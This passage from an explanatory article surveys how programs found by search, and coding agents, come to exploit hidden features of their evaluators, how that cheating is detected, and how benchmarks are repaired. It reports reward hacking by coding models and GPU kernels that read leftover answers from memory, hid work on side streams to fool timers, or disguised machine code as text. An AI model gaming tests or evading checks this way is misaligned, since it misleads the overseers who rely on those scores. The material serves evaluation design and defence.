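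*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared several methods of detecting cheating by two coding agents on 154 programming problems. On the 145 problems with fair tests, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case. On the nine with faulty or ambiguous tests, it raised two false alarms and missed two cases. The sample contained only 12 known cases, and there may be others that no method caught, because people reviewed mainly the programs that at least one method had flagged.

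Held-out tests added little. Three programs from Claude Code passed them with shortcuts that did not solve the general problem, while some legitimate programs failed on a single unusual case. An alarm for changes to the test files went off six times when Google's Gemini agent deleted a test script, although its solutions were correct. Gabor and colleagues think the agent was probably tidying up.

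*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) found much weaker performance on longer records. Its collection has 268 synthetic examples of cheating and 249 honest ones. The best model, GPT-5.2, had a "detection rate" of 45% when it saw one record at a time and 63% when it could compare several.

That rate is a macro F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms for both kinds of record, not the share of cheating that the model caught. On this collection, a coin toss would score about 50%, and a reviewer that raised no false alarms but caught only one cheat in eight would score about 45%. Deshpande and colleagues report that 3.5% of the honest records received unanimous flags, so each individual review must have a false-alarm rate of at least 3.5%.

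False alarms matter most when cheating is rare. Suppose 20 programs in 1,000 cheat, and a reviewer catches 60% of them and wrongly flags 3.5% of the rest. The reviewer will flag 12 cheating programs and about 34 honest ones, so only about a quarter of the flagged programs will be cheating.

A reviewer should also look for exploits that failed. Jiang, Li and colleagues point out in *HACKTRACE* (2026) that an agent may delete one failing test and still fail another. They trained detectors on 133,009 records from a small coding model. When the agents could edit the tests, detectors trained on all attempts were good at recognising attempts, including failed ones, but detectors trained only on successful exploits were poor at it. Their best detector also uses the coding model's internal calculations, so it cannot audit a finished program if those are unavailable.

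Models can also check for ordinary errors. Lange and colleagues built three reviewers for GPU kernels, one each for compilation (82% accurate), memory access (80%) and numerical correctness (73%). They tuned each reviewer on only 30 kernels, half of them faulty, so guessing would be right half the time. They used the reviewers to choose which kernels to test on real hardware, not to replace the tests.

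A model that checks the published multiplexer rules only for cheating would find nothing, because they contain no stored answers and no code that interferes with a test. To discover that the rules depend on how the engine breaks ties, the model would need to know the engine's method and consider what would happen under another one. The studies above did not measure how well models do this.

### Which method finds which dependence

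| Method | Choice between rules | Pattern in test data | Leftover files or memory | Simulated or real physics | Gap in scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write out implicit conditions | yes, if the engine's method is known | no | no | no | no |
| Change one feature, keep the inputs | yes | yes, if the pattern is in their order | yes, if runs change order | yes, if the physics changes | yes, with stricter scoring |
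| Run elsewhere | only if the new engine chooses differently | no | yes, after a full reset | often | no |
| Knock out parts | partly, from the outputs | rarely | if the test removes the leftovers | shows which parts matter | if removing needed code costs nothing |
| Prove correctness | states it as an assumption | yes, if the proof covers all inputs | only if the model includes them | only if the model includes it | yes, with a full specification |
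| Trace ancestry | if replayed in a second engine | sometimes | often, from unexplained jumps | sometimes | often, from sudden jumps |
| Language-model review | not measured | sometimes, for stored answers | not measured separately | not measured | often in short programs, less in large projects |

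## How can an evaluation be built so that hidden dependences do not pay?

An audit examines a program after the search has finished. The people who run a search can also change the evaluator beforehand, so that a program loses points if it relies on the wrong feature. Charles Ofria needed three attempts to do this when he tried to stop his digital organisms from copying themselves faster.

### Three repairs to one test

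Lehman and colleagues report that organisms passed Ofria's first test by recognising its fixed inputs and not copying themselves while it ran. This worked because his rule removed only mutants that copied themselves faster than their parents.

Once the inputs were random, organisms could no longer use them to recognize the test, but the system tested each mutant only once, when the mutation occurred. An organism that performed a rewarded task half of the time had a 50% chance of passing, and its line could then benefit from the task for as long as it survived.

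A made-up example shows why those odds were good enough. Suppose ordinary organisms double in number once an hour, and mutants that perform the task half of the time double 1.5 times an hour. The test removes 50 of 100 such mutants. After two hours the other 50 have doubled three times and number 400, the same as the descendants of 100 ordinary organisms, and from then on the mutants outnumber them.

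Testing each mutant ten times would cut the chance of passing from one in two to one in 1,024 for a mutant that performs the task half the time. But a mutant passes a test by not performing the task, so one that performed it only 5% of the time would still pass all ten tests about 60% of the time. Repeated tests would make performing the task at random a less effective way to pass, but wouldn't stop it from working.

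Ofria's third repair, which tracked copying rates along each line of descent, probably worked because organisms no longer faced a separate test that they could recognise or pass by luck. The system now measured the same copying rate that gave an organism its advantage.

### Jakobi's method for robots

Measuring every candidate under the conditions of real use is often too slow. Nick Jakobi, who evolved robot controllers at the University of Sussex, cites a collision-avoidance experiment that took 65 hours to run 100 generations on a real robot. A simulation is faster, but a controller may come to rely on something that is true only in the simulation.

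*Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) divides a simulation into two parts. The "base set" contains the interactions between the robot and its surroundings that a controller is allowed to use, such as how the wheels respond to commands. The "implementation aspects" are everything else, which the simulation needs in order to run but which has no basis in reality.

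Each candidate gets several trials, and the implementation aspects change randomly between trials. A controller that relies on them does badly in some trials, which lowers its average score. Jakobi also varies the base set slightly, so that controllers learn to tolerate errors in the model.

The variation has to come between trials, because programs can evolve to rely on noise that is present in every trial. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey simulated the Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot, in *Noise and The Reality Gap*. Jakobi reports that when the simulation was noisier than reality, some controllers evolved to use the extra noise and then failed on the real robot.

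Jakobi first tested the method on a T-shaped maze. A Khepera robot drove down a corridor, passed a light on its left or right, and had to turn towards that side at the junction. Instead of modelling the junction, his simulation moved the robot from one straight corridor to the middle of another, facing the wall. This put a continuous wall behind the robot where a real maze has an opening, so he made the sensor readings from that part of the wall unreliable. They were high in some trials, low in others and random in the rest. He also varied the width and length of the corridors, the robot's starting angle and the length of the lit section.

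The search took about four hours and would have taken an estimated 17 months on a real robot. Jakobi loaded one evolved controller onto a Khepera robot and ran it 60 times in real mazes of three widths. The robot turned the right way every time, even in an 11 cm corridor, although the simulated corridors were never narrower than 13 cm.

In the second, harder task, a robot with a camera had to approach a white triangle and avoid a white square. Other researchers at Sussex had already evolved controllers for this task on the real robot, and the best were about 80% reliable in suitable lighting. They failed completely when the laboratory switched on a set of flashing lamps, the "disco lights". Scoring the controllers in the real world had not prevented a hidden dependence on the lighting, because the lighting had stayed much the same during scoring.

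Jakobi's simulation assumed very little about light. On a brightness scale from 0 to 15, a camera pixel aimed at a shape returned 14 or 15, and one aimed at a black wall returned anything from 0 to 13. The values within each range sometimes changed over time or as the robot turned, and sometimes stayed constant. Pixels aimed at the floor or ceiling could return any value, so they were useless to a controller.

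Under the disco lights, the controller Jakobi tested reached the triangle in 98 of 100 trials with the triangle on the right and in 97 of 100 with it on the left. During one of the five failures, Jakobi was polishing the robot's rails and his body blocked the lamps.

These are strong results for such crude simulations, but they don't isolate the effect of the variation. Jakobi reports no comparison runs without the variation, and he tested one controller per task on the real robots. He also changed the type of neural network for the second task, because runs with the original type repeatedly failed to produce reliable controllers in his simulation.

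### Varying the order of rules

In a search for rule sets, the inputs and their correct outputs belong in the base set. The order in which the engine tries the rules can count as an implementation aspect, and the evaluator can shuffle it between trials.

On the 6-input multiplexer, shuffling would end the tie between the six-entry list and the eight stand-alone rules. The rules always score 64 out of 64, while the list averages about 53 when shuffled and has a one-in-900 chance of a perfect score in two shuffles in a row.

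An average can still rank a dependent program above an incomplete but independent one. Six of the eight stand-alone rules score 48 in every order, so the list has a higher average. The evaluator could instead use each program's worst score. The list's worst score is also 48, so they would tie and the dependent program would lose its advantage.

Other features of software can vary in the same way:

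| Feature a program might rely on | What the evaluator can do |
|---|---|
| How the engine settles conflicts between rules | choose at random among the rules that apply |
| Order of the fitness cases | shuffle them for each trial |
| Contents of unused memory | fill it with random values before each run |
| Length of a simulator's time steps | draw it from a range for each trial |

Thompson's plan to evolve circuits across several chips applied the same idea to hardware.

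### Repairs to GPU benchmarks

Since Sakana's search found answers left in memory, researchers have repaired several evaluators for GPU kernels. The simplest repair, used in *Kevin*, was to run each candidate before the reference instead of after it. A kernel that calculated only part of its output could no longer get the rest from results the reference had left in memory.

*CUDA-L1* (2025), which describes another kernel-writing model, reports that some kernels exploited the timer. A GPU can run several queues of tasks, called streams, at once. The benchmark timed only the main stream, so a kernel could move its work to another stream and seem to finish early. The repaired timer waits for every stream. Other kernels returned an object whose values had not yet been computed. The repaired check accepts only an ordinary block of numbers that already has valid memory.

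Lange and colleagues built a new benchmark, robust-kbench, that tests each kernel with several input sizes and starting states. They also looked for tasks on which a check would accept wrong answers. For example, softmax over a long list produces proportions that may all be below 0.01. If the check tolerates errors of up to 0.01, a kernel that writes only zeros will pass.

*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Nvidia, combines many such defences. Each kernel runs in its own process, so it cannot affect later ones. Before every timed run, the evaluator clears the GPU's cache and copies the inputs to new memory addresses. The new addresses stop a kernel from saving its answer during the correctness check and using the inputs' address to find it again during timing. The evaluator also repeats the correctness check with random inputs and looks for changes to its timing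 functions.

Lin and colleagues also calculate how fast a kernel could possibly be. The shortest possible time is the larger of these two quantities:

- total calculations ÷ the chip's maximum calculations per second
- total data moved ÷ the chip's maximum data rate

In one example from Lin and colleagues, a kernel has to move about 126 MB of data. At 8 terabytes per second that takes about 0.016 milliseconds, but the calculations take 0.06 milliseconds, so the shortest possible running time is 0.06 milliseconds. If a kernel appears to finish sooner, Lin and colleagues check both the kernel and the calculated limit for errors.

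The limit can't rule out every false speed-up. If the reference takes 0.6 milliseconds, a claimed speed-up of 50 times is impossible, but a false speed-up of eight times stays within the limit. The limit can also wrongly rule out a real speed-up, because it depends on the size of the inputs and not their values. If a matrix is mostly zeros, a good kernel can skip work that the formula counts as necessary.

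### How much of the earlier success survived

In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) retested kernels from seven language models. One example shows that an evaluator has to choose carefully what to vary. The task was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. The standard test inputs were all between 0 and 1, so the correct output was the input itself. A kernel by GPT-5.5 returned the input unchanged whenever it had the size used in the test, which gave a recorded speed-up of 374 times.

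The kernel calculated ReLU correctly for any other size, so an evaluator that changed the input size would have found nothing wrong, even if it had included negative numbers. Zhang and colleagues kept the size fixed and ran each kernel on the original inputs, then on the same inputs multiplied by 3, multiplied by 0.01, and with their signs reversed. Reversing the signs exposed the most failures.

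They also made the comparison fairer by turning on a faster PyTorch mode for matrix calculations, which takes one line of code. The table shows their results for GPT-5.5.

| Tasks | Change to the evaluation | Average speed-up before | Average speed-up after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | add hidden tests | 1.37 | 1.17 |
| Single operations | also use faster PyTorch | 1.17 | 0.90 |
| All tasks | both changes | 1.43 | 0.88 |

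An average below 1 means the kernels were slower than PyTorch overall. GPT-5.5's kernels still beat PyTorch on 53% of the problems. Most of the drop came from the faster version of PyTorch, which corrected an unfair comparison but exposed no hidden dependence. The hidden tests alone affected 11.6% of the problems, the faster version alone affected 21.2%, and both affected another 2.4%.

Zhang and colleagues then had two language models review 453 kernels that were still faster than PyTorch. Both models flagged the same six, and people confirmed that four of them were exploits. There may have been more exploits, since people checked only the kernels both models had flagged. The researchers dealt with the four by asking for new kernels without showing the test inputs to the models that wrote them.

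Lin and colleagues ran an AI system on their benchmark to produce strong kernels for comparison, and flagged 14.5% of its submissions for gaming the evaluation.

### What the repairs cost

A varied evaluation takes longer. Lin and colleagues time each kernel 150 times on each set of input sizes, and most problems have 16 sets, which makes 2,400 timed runs per kernel. Zhang and colleagues time a kernel ten times on one set.

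Random variation also adds noise to the scores, so the search may discard a better program because of an unlucky shuffle. When the evaluator shuffles the six-entry multiplexer list once, the score typically differs from its average by about 4.5 points. Averaging over ten shuffles reduces this to about 1.4 points but takes ten times as many runs.

Variation may also eliminate good compact programs. In the simple count for the 11-input multiplexer, varying how the engine chooses would leave only the longest of the 4,096 perfect rule sets. Jakobi warns that with too much variation, reliable controllers may not evolve at all.

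Some defences also restrict programs that do not exploit the evaluation. Lin and colleagues ban extra streams because kernels can hide work there, although streams also have legitimate uses. They accept this restriction because they expect most large-language-model kernels to gain little from extra streams.

The most serious limit is that nobody can vary a feature they have not noticed. Jakobi says that implementation aspects can be hard to spot, and *CUDA-L1* claims that nobody can anticipate exploits before training begins. Exploits that earlier projects have published are an exception, but new ones keep appearing. Lin and colleagues found kernels that contained ready-made machine code disguised as text, which hid it from anyone reviewing the source.

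A partial safeguard is to run a search against the evaluator before relying on it. Lin and colleagues had an AI system try every proposed problem and dropped those whose definitions it could exploit. They also have a person review any kernel before it becomes a new standard for comparison. These steps can catch only the exploits that the AI system uses or the reviewer recognises.

Models and searches can also learn to defeat published defences. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model could anticipate their four fixed input changes, much as Ofria's organisms adapted to his fixed inputs. They add that a search could learn to game the hidden tests if it were told which ones it had failed.

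### Making the feature part of the specification

The designer can declare a feature part of the specification instead of varying it, and keep it the same whenever people use the program. In Jakobi's terms, this moves the feature into the base set. The evaluation stays fast, and compact solutions remain available to the search.

EC-Star's developers could state that lower-numbered outputs take precedence. A short test would then show whether the published 11-input solution works in another engine. The test needs only eight cases, one for each address, with the selected data bit set to 1 and the other seven set to 0. The output is 1 only if the engine chooses the right bit. None of the rules tests a data bit, so an engine that passes will be right on all 2,048 combinations of inputs, provided its choice between rules depends only on which rules apply and not on chance.

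Researchers can reasonably disagree about which features to declare. Zhang and colleagues kept input sizes fixed because programmers often write fast kernels for one size, while Lange and colleagues varied them because they wanted kernels that would work well in more settings. A kernel built for one size is a good choice for someone who always uses that size, as long as the size is documented.

Declaring a dependence helps only if users can reproduce the feature involved. They can copy a rule of precedence, but not the patch of silicon that Thompson's circuit used. They also can't use a kernel that needs the right answer already in memory, because anyone who had that answer would not need the kernel.
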